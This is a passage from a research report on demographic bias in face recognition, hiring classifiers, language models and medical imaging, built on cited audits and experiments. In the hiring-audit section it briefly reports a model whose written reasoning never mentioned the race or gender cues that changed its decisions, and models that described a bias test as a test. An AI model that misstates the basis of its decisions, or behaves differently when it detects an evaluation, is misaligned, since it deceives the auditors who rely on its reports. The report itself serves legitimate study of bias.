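| People in the gallery | False match rate 0.00001 | False match rate 0.0001 |
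|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that everybody in the gallery is equally easy to confuse with the person in the photograph, but most false matches occur between members of the same group. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 people belong to the group with the higher rate, and the others almost never match, the chance of a false hit for a member of that group falls back to about 9.5%. The chance rises for a group that police have photographed more often than its share of the population, because its members make up more of the gallery.

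NIST warns that the formula does not apply to every product. Some search algorithms do more than compare the photograph with each template in turn and sort the scores, so testers have to measure their false positives in actual searches.

Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say the 50 most similar faces, and an officer looks through them. Every search for somebody who is not in the gallery therefore produces false candidates, whatever the person's race. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate then no longer matter, and that much depends on how well people judge the candidates.

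### Tests of British police systems

British police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An algorithm from the company Cognitec compares images from sources such as security cameras and doorbells with these photographs.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this algorithm in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. The gallery held equal numbers of photographs of Asian, Black and white women and men, so, unlike in NIST's test, group size cannot explain the differences. Ethnicity and gender were self-reported.

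Without a threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table below shows the results with a threshold. The second column gives the share of searches for people in the gallery that found the right person, and the others give the share of searches for people not in the gallery that produced a false hit.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
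|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false hits were more than 100 times as common for Black people as for white people. That ratio is very uncertain because the figure for white people probably comes from a single false hit. At 0.70 the ratio was only 4.4, but the difference between the two rates was 39 percentage points, compared with about 5 at 0.80.

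At a threshold of 0.80, the false-hit rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference hidden by the average for Black people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all false hits, but the algorithm then found 86.9% of the Black people who were in the gallery, compared with 91.3% of the white people and 97.9% of the Asian people.

A false hit in such a search affects the person whose custody photograph the software returns, not the unknown person on the camera. So the National Physical Laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of these candidates, although they are 69% of the people arrested. Asian men would make up 27%, although they are 7% of the people arrested. The actual shares will differ because the real database is not balanced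 like the test gallery.

The Home Office writes that police use a setting at which the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99%. The Home Office describes the problem as more false inclusions of some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every result, and that a match alone is never evidence. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work.

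Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that officials had known of the bias for more than a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure to address it, complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Setting the match threshold therefore partly means deciding how many innocent people's photographs officers should look at to avoid missing the person they are looking for.

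The Home Office has since bought another algorithm and planned to try it in operation in early 2026. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), across a wide range of thresholds, it found the right person in all 3,513 searches and produced no false hits in 3,914 others, so error rates did not differ between groups. At a looser threshold that produced false hits in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant.

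This is a large improvement on the same photographs, but the real task is harder because the test images were mostly sharp and well posed, and the national database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery. A false hit rate of 0.01% would probably have gone unnoticed in the test, but it would grow to about 1% in the national database.

The National Physical Laboratory also tested a system that scans passers-by in the street. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and compared their faces with 180,000 photographs. At a threshold of 50, the system gave false alerts in 2.7% of Black women's walks and none of white people's, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. At 55, which some police deployments have used, the differences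 were not significant, and the laboratory calls the system equitable at that setting.

However, there were only seven false alerts at that threshold, involving two Black people and one Asian person, which is too few to show whether a gap exists. The stronger argument for the higher threshold is that it makes errors of any kind rare. For a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 people at a threshold of 55. About 38,000 people walked past on the busiest day of filming, so there would be around seven false alerts if the crowd resembled the volunteers.

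### Is skewed training data the whole explanation?

Two findings suggest that training data is decisive. Tian and colleagues reversed the gap between groups by changing whose faces were in the training data. Grother and colleagues at NIST found that some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the opposite of the usual pattern. The developers of those algorithms probably had many more East Asian faces to train on, although NIST did not see the training data.

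Image quality explains some of the remaining differences, but mainly for false non-matches. If a camera underexposes dark skin, or points at the wrong angle for somebody very tall, two photographs of the same person look less alike. In the standardised US mugshots, Black people were among those with the lowest false non-match rates, but in the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Both tests used the same algorithms, so the difference probably came from the photographs. However, NIST finds that false match rates differ between groups even when the images are excellent.

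Part of the gap in accuracy between women and men comes from how people wear their hair in the test photographs, which adding more women to the training data would not change. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2023) point out that beards and moustaches make men look more different from one another, and that women's and men's hairstyles cover different parts of the face. When they chose test photographs in which hair covered women's and men's faces to a similar degree, most of the gender gap disappeared, with both matchers they tested and for both white and African American faces.

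The most direct test of the explanation is to train on balanced data and see whether a gap remains. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same network on a collection with equal numbers of Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian people, and on a larger, unbalanced one. They measured inequality on a scale where 0 means equal error rates across groups and 1 means that all errors fall on one group. They also used a second test collection, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which they divided by ethnicity and gender.

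| Test and type of error | Balanced training data | Larger, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| RFW, false matches | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| BFW, false matches | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| RFW, false non-matches | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| BFW, false non-matches | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on balanced data made false matches much more equal across groups on BFW but not on RFW, and considerable inequality remained on both tests. It also made false non-matches less equal on both. The RFW result for false matches is weak evidence either way, because different networks' scores differ in regular steps of about 0.06, as expected if each score rested on only about eleven false matches. The unbalanced collection was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

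Linghu and colleagues also found that training a deeper network on the same balanced data increased inequality in false matches, from 0.64 to 0.88 on RFW and from 0.44 to 0.64 on BFW. Because the training data stayed the same, its proportions cannot be the only cause of the inequality.

Bultygov and colleagues question whether training data needs to be balanced at all. They compared published results for networks trained on a balanced collection and on much larger, skewed ones. A network trained on WebFace12M, a skewed collection, had the smallest spread in accuracy between the four RFW groups, with a standard deviation of 0.34 percentage points. The smallest spread for balanced training was 0.49.

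But this kind of accuracy uses a separate threshold chosen for each group, while real systems normally apply one threshold to everybody. With a shared threshold, the same WebFace12M network still produced 4.8 to 6.7 times as many false matches in the other groups as among Caucasian faces. More data of the same kind helped only a little, since a network of the same design trained on the smaller WebFace4M produced 5.6 to 8.0 times as many.

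So models trained on the large skewed datasets rank pairs within each group as well as models trained on balanced ones, but they may still falsely match strangers more often in some groups when one threshold applies to everyone. The evidence supports skewed data as one cause of these gaps, and probably a major one, but training on equal numbers of people from each group does not guarantee that their templates will be equally spread out. Photographs of one group may be less varied, or its faces may differ in details that a network learns more slowly. Using balanced data, Linghu and colleagues made false match rates more even in most of their tests by changing the loss to push apart the most similar strangers within each group. The ordinary loss can evidently leave some groups' templates crowded together even when every group is equally common in the data.

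## Race and gender inferred from names, dialect and wording

Text is the easiest place to test whether a model uses a cue to race or gender or only encodes it. Researchers can replace "she" with "he", or one name with another, run the model again and compare the outputs. They can't easily change the race of a face in a photograph without changing anything else.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software that gave job applicants between one and five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés, mostly from men, that the company had received over ten years. By 2015, the company had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, as Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed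 bias against women*.

Amazon's recruiting software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to particular terms, but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. The software also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

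Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and did not report how large the penalties were or how many women they affected. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin also doesn't say what label the models learned to predict, and the explanation for the penalty depends on it. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and Amazon hired 10% of each group. The word "women's" would not predict who got hired, so a model trained to predict hiring would have no basis for penalizing it. The penalty would make sense if Amazon had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men, or if the models scored applicants higher for resembling past ones. A shortage of women's résumés doesn't fully explain the penalty.

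### Biographies without names

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a similar task with public data in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They took gender labels from the pronouns.

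The simplest classifier was based only on which words appeared in a biography. It correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those correctly identified, an effect closely related to bias amplification. Across occupations, the larger the share of women, the better the classifier did on women relative to men, with a correlation of 0.85.

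To test whether the classifiers used explicit signs of gender, the researchers deleted first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with the simplest classifier, 12.2% with one that averaged word embeddings, and 4.6% with a neural network that processed the words in order. For example, some female rappers were classified as models until the gendered words in their biographies were swapped.

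De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained new classifiers on biographies without first names, gendered pronouns or titles such as "Mr". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gender gaps shrank, but some remained large. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the gender gap and women's share of an occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

The stripped biographies still contained clues to gender. The researchers trained separate classifiers to predict gender from them, using equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. A classifier based on word lists was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother", but many others correlate weakly with gender, too many to delete.

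A classifier can lower its loss by using such words even when it isn't trained to predict gender. Physicians and surgeons write about similar things, but the two occupations have different shares of women, so a hint about gender helps to tell them apart. The occupation network gave more weight to "women" after the researchers removed names and pronouns. It also gave considerable weight to "she" in test biographies, although the word never appeared in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the ready-made word embeddings, which carry information about words missing from the training data.

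Such weights suggest that the network uses gender, but they don't prove it. Part of the remaining gap could come from women and men specialising in different parts of an occupation, if the classifier recognises some specialisms more easily than others.

### What an input swap proves

If a model always gives the same output for the same text, and two texts differ in one word, any difference between their outputs comes from that word. A correlation in the training data can't show that a model uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) demonstrated this in *UNMASK* with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same examples to judge how one sentence relates to another. In these examples, "never" was associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). They edited out "never" and similar cues while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT used nine of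 the ten cues tested, while RoBERTa used six and did not use cues for contradiction that BERT had learned.

If changing only the name changes a model's output, the model is using the name, but not necessarily race or gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also convey education, income and citizenship. First names can suggest age too, because they go in and out of fashion. If a model rates an applicant lower with a name common in poor Black families than with one common in rich white families, it may be responding to race, class or both. Testing many names for each group prevents one unusual name from determining the result, but doesn't separate race from class if the two are correlated across the whole list. Titles pose a similar problem. "Mrs" indicates that a woman is married, and Keita and colleagues found that this affected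 GPT-3.5's salary estimates.

A swap can also miss part of a model's use of gender, because changing "she" to "he" in a biography leaves "husband" and "women's" in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that their swap shows only what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. A person of the other gender might have had a different career and written a different biography.

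### Dialect

A text can suggest its writer's race without any name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how language models respond to African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, with broadly similar results.

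The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the African American version and 1% after the standard one, it associates the word more strongly with the dialect. The prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers asked the models about African Americans explicitly. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the group and with the dialect:

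| Model | African Americans, named explicitly | Speakers of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

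The models' associations with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes about African Americans that Americans expressed in a 1933 study, but were more negative.

Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In invented trials where the only evidence was a tweet-length text, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show that dialect influences the models' outputs but do not predict error rates in real use.

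The standard translations may also sound more formal or more educated than the originals, which is the same problem as with names that signal class. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general dislike of nonstandard writing could not adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future, were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

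Larger models processed the dialect better but had stronger negative associations with it. Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, didn't weaken these associations. GPT-3.5, which had this training, made much more positive explicit statements about African Americans than its predecessor GPT-3, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers filter out open racism and train against it, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach models to treat the two dialects equally.

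Somewhat newer models still show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024. The models rated the same pairs of tweets, each with a dialect and a standard version, for 12 traits. The standard versions got better ratings on average, mostly by small to moderate margins. When the models saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, for DeepSeek-V3 by about half. Some other LLaMA versions showed weaker effects in this comparison.

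Naming the dialects in the side-by-side test widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit. But the earlier study named African Americans, while this one named a dialect, and a model may have learned to describe a group favorably without judging its members' writing fairly.

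### Job applications under different names

Economists test employers by sending them applications that are identical except for the name, and name-swap tests of hiring do the same with language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way. They took about 6,000 real job postings, invented 24,024 pairs of candidates with typically Black and typically white names, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The table gives the gaps in the share of "yes" answers for some of the models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that white or male names got a higher share of "yes" answers.

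| Model | Released | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
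| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour white names. Its gap of two percentage points was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a field experiment with large US employers. Because it accepted 91% of all candidates, this gap meant it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, two of them only by a narrow statistical margin, and four showed no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women.

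Gao and colleagues suspect that later training first overcorrected the bias learned from text and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and the newest model, GLM-5.1, still had a larger gap than most.

Models that show almost no bias in a simple hiring test can show it when the test includes details about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, which left almost no gap between races or genders in a simple test. Gaps appeared when they added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white ones. Across all the tests the gaps reached 12 points,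 always in favour of Black or female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signs of race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

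Bias persisted when names were removed, because a college could also signal race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly white, such as Georgetown. The models they tested favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, so this result alone cannot prove that the models used race. The researchers therefore edited the models' internal numbers to neutralise a pattern that distinguished Black from white people in separate examples, and the gap shrank considerably. This suggests that the colleges affected the decisions at least partly through race.

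In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care to test five newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes/no hiring decisions, the average gap for Black names was −0.2 points, with a margin of −0.5 to +0.2. Being listed first in a ranking helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or gender, and possibly more.

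These newer models may treat names more equally, but the tests used short prompts without the company details that had revealed the gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study. When given one application under four names, the models also ranked all four equally every time and, if asked about the task's purpose, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also gave equal ranks when only a hobby differed, so the ties reveal little about how they would treat candidates with different qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality. The models rarely described this task as a test unless the question offered that answer.

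The direction of bias can also depend on the decision. Keita and colleagues created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women's names when Gao and colleagues tested interview decisions. A model might favour women for interviews and still give them lower salary estimates, perhaps because its training text reflects lower pay for women.

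In addition to changing names and pronouns, Keita and colleagues used words such as "empathetic" in the female versions and "decisive" in the male ones. When they varied the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it clearly in only four. Much of the gap came from descriptions that a man or a woman could use, but a study that changed everything at once would have attributed the whole gap to gender.

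Models can also infer an applicant's background without any detectable effect on their decisions. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés that had no names and listed English as the only language. They varied a short passage about community work and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right with the most obvious cues, and right between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time with the faintest.

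Yet when the same models scored the résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. When the researchers made the models choose between two résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first. This looked like severe bias until the researchers allowed ties, when the apparent bias vanished. The final yes/no decisions are weaker evidence of equal treatment, because most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so no difference could appear.

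## Race and sex in medical images that doctors cannot see

Neural networks can predict a patient's gender from a photograph of the back of the eye and a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although specialists who look at these images every day had not thought it possible. Doctors cannot see the cues the networks use, so they cannot guess how a model might treat them, as a recruiter could with the word "women's" in a résumé. It is still unclear whether the cues to race lie in patients' bodies or in the way hospitals take and process the images.

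### Gender in photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from a quick, cheap picture of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict known risk factors, including age, smoking, blood pressure and gender.

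The networks predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.97 on new photographs of 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study whose participants are mostly white. They did equally well on 999 patients of a US eye-screening service, most of them Hispanic. Until then, researchers had not thought that gender could be measured from retinal photographs. The networks also predicted ethnicity, though less well. Their agreement with the recorded labels was 0.60 in the British group and 0.75 in the American one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

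The researchers trained smaller networks that also produce maps showing which parts of the eye most influenced the prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 of these maps for each task without knowing what the network was predicting. The maps for gender mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they don't explain what differs there between women and men. The networks that scored 0.97 performed better than the ones that produced the maps and may have used other cues.

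Poplin and colleagues trained their networks to predict gender, so their result shows that a network can extract gender from the image. It would be a stronger finding if a diagnostic network learned to do this without being trained to.

### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, did the same for race. They used three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients in total: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and one from Emory University in Atlanta. The study used patients' self-reported race as labels and covered Asian, Black and white patients. It left out Hispanic patients, whom the collections recorded differently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

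The researchers trained a network on each collection and tested it on new patients from all three. The table gives the AUROC for telling Black patients from the others.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

All of these scores are above 0.95. For Asian and white patients, the scores at other hospitals ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. A network that recognised only the quirks of one hospital would have done much worse at the others.

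For other kinds of image, the networks only had to tell Black patients from white ones. On chest CT scans, the AUROC was 0.96 for patients from the collection the networks were trained on, and 0.87 and 0.90 for patients from two others. It was around 0.9 for X-rays of the hand and the neck, and 0.81 for mammograms. Most of these collections had fewer than 1,000 patients, though the mammograms came from about 27,000 women. A later study, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, reached 0.951 on mammograms.

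Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,296 patients that conflicts with these results. In that study, a network predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of only 0.66. They suspect the AUROC was low because the network had learned most of its features from other hospitals' X-rays and only its final layers were trained to predict race.

Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three radiologists with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging labelled the race, sex and age of 480 patients from their X-rays, and a probe predicted the same attributes from a network's embeddings. The study concluded that the network encoded this information beyond human levels. But the probe had learned from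 labelled examples, and the radiologists had no practice at the task. Nobody knows how well a person could do after studying thousands of labelled X-rays.

### Ruling out the obvious cues

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Racial groups in the US differ on average in body build, breast density and the diseases they have, so a network might infer race from one of these differences. If so, a model given only this information should also predict race well.

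| Information given to the model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

All of these are far below the scores for the images. Among patients with similar body mass indexes, the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. They also scored above 0.91 for every race on X-rays with no recorded abnormality.

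Disease is the hardest of these explanations to exclude. The labels record only whether each of 14 findings is present, but an image also shows how severe a disease is and what it looks like. In another test, the researchers trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, and its AUROC was 0.75, well above guessing but far below 0.98. Disease may have contributed to the higher score, or the network trained on balanced data may have scored lower because it had fewer training images, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding some.

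Bone density was another possible cue, because Black Americans have denser bones on average and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. The researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, which removes differences among the brightest areas, and trained new networks. The AUROC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. This is evidence against bone density as the main cue, but bone shapes remained visible, and the researchers could not check how much bone tissue the cap had missed.

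They also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. *Reading Race*, the preprint of this study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports how well networks could then tell white patients from the others. Blacking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one square reached 0.87 to 0.88 if the square was in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 in the bottom row. So neither a technician's letter in one corner nor any single organ can be the whole explanation, although networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone.

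The researchers also trained new networks on filtered X-rays. They used a mathematical procedure called the Fourier transform to separate each image's coarse patterns, such as the outline of the chest, from its fine ones, such as edges and texture, and then removed one kind or the other. Networks trained without the fine patterns predicted race well until the images became badly blurred. Networks trained without the coarse patterns still predicted it well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. A network therefore needs no recognisable anatomy to predict race. This is less mysterious than it looks, because removing coarse patterns takes away most of what people use to recognise an image but leaves much of the fine detail in the pixel values.

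Similarly, the AUROC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to as little as 160 × 160 pixels, and even 4 × 4 images gave better results than guessing. The information is spread across the whole picture and across coarse and fine detail, as one would expect if many weak cues contributed.

### Grey levels, X-ray views and exposure

If 16 pixels are enough to beat guessing, overall brightness may carry some of the information. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, using only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey in each of 298,827 chest X-rays. Shuffling an image's pixels would not change these percentages, so they carry no information about shape.

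The best model reached an AUROC of 0.77 for telling Black patients from all others, and most of the other results were between 0.6 and 0.7. The 0.77 came from data pooled across hospitals with different shares of Black patients, so the model may have partly recognised the hospital, as the pneumonia classifier did from the metal token. Grey levels also partly reflect body build. A larger body absorbs more radiation, and Burns and colleagues point out that traces of this remain in the counts.

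They then restricted the data to images taken with one model of X-ray machine, at a single tube voltage (which sets the energy of the rays) and within a narrow range of exposure (which sets their amount). Networks that received the full images scored 0.99 with or without these restrictions. A network can therefore predict race almost perfectly without differences in machine, voltage or exposure, though these may help.

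The direction of the beam is another possible cue. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, and the rays enter through the back. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the rays entering from the front, which makes the heart look larger. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and found more recorded abnormalities in the front-entry view, including more than three times the odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Some of the difference reflects how ill the patients were, and some may reflect the technique. If one racial group gets the bedside view more often, the view is a clue to race.

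Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that such technical factors do influence networks trained to predict race. A single yes/no cue can explain only part of the scores, however. Its AUROC follows from how often it occurs in each group:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of one group with the cue − share of the other group with it)

If 60% of one group's X-rays and 40% of another's used the bedside view, predicting the group from the view alone would give an AUROC of 0.6. An AUROC of 0.98 would require shares as far apart as 98% and 2%.

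Lotter also found that correcting for technical differences, without using patients' race, reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which a network more often labels ill patients from some groups as healthy. One such correction is to set a separate decision threshold for each view. In a hypothetical example, a classifier with one threshold catches 90% of ill patients in the bedside view and 70% in the standing view, regardless of racial group. If 60% of the ill patients in group A and 40% in group B have the bedside view, the classifier catches 82% of ill patients in group A and 78% in group B. Separate thresholds that each catch 80% of the ill patients in their own view, again regardless of group, would give 80% in both groups.

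### Putting the difference into words

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the cues in plain English. Their system compares two sets of X-rays. One model writes a caption for each image in a small sample, and a language model uses the captions and images to propose differences between the sets. A third model scores how well each proposal fits every image, and the system ranks the proposals by the gap between the two sets' average scores. It then repeats the process with the best proposals and enlarged parts of the images. In a test on 57 pairs of sets with a known difference, its top-ranked answer scored 47%, with half marks for partial matches.

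The researchers trained a network to classify race using 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from Asian, Black and white patients. It was right about 75% of the time. They then compared the X-rays it classified as white or Asian with more than 95% confidence.

The descriptions for the white set mentioned medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs, and abnormalities, such as a large hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Seven of the ten main descriptions for the Asian set, but none of those for the white set, stressed that the X-rays looked normal, with phrases such as "well-expanded lungs". Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction of race from medical images.

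The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. The system's captioning and ranking models were built for radiology, so it tends to describe what radiologists write about. It would probably not list a cue that no radiologist has noticed. The researchers also did not remove the devices to see whether the network's predictions changed, so the descriptions show how the two sets differ but not which differences the network used. Their network was far less accurate than those of Gichoya and colleagues, which recognised race even in X-rays with no recorded abnormality. The study does suggest that a network with limited training can predict race with some accuracy by telling sicker patients from healthier ones.

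### Heart and brain scans

Heart scans allow a more direct test of where the information about race is, because researchers can remove the heart from the image or keep only the heart. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 218 Black and 218 white people from UK Biobank, matched for age and sex. They trained networks to predict race from different versions of the images, a task where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

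| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Image cropped to the heart | 55.4% |
| Only the outlines of the heart chambers | 74.2% |

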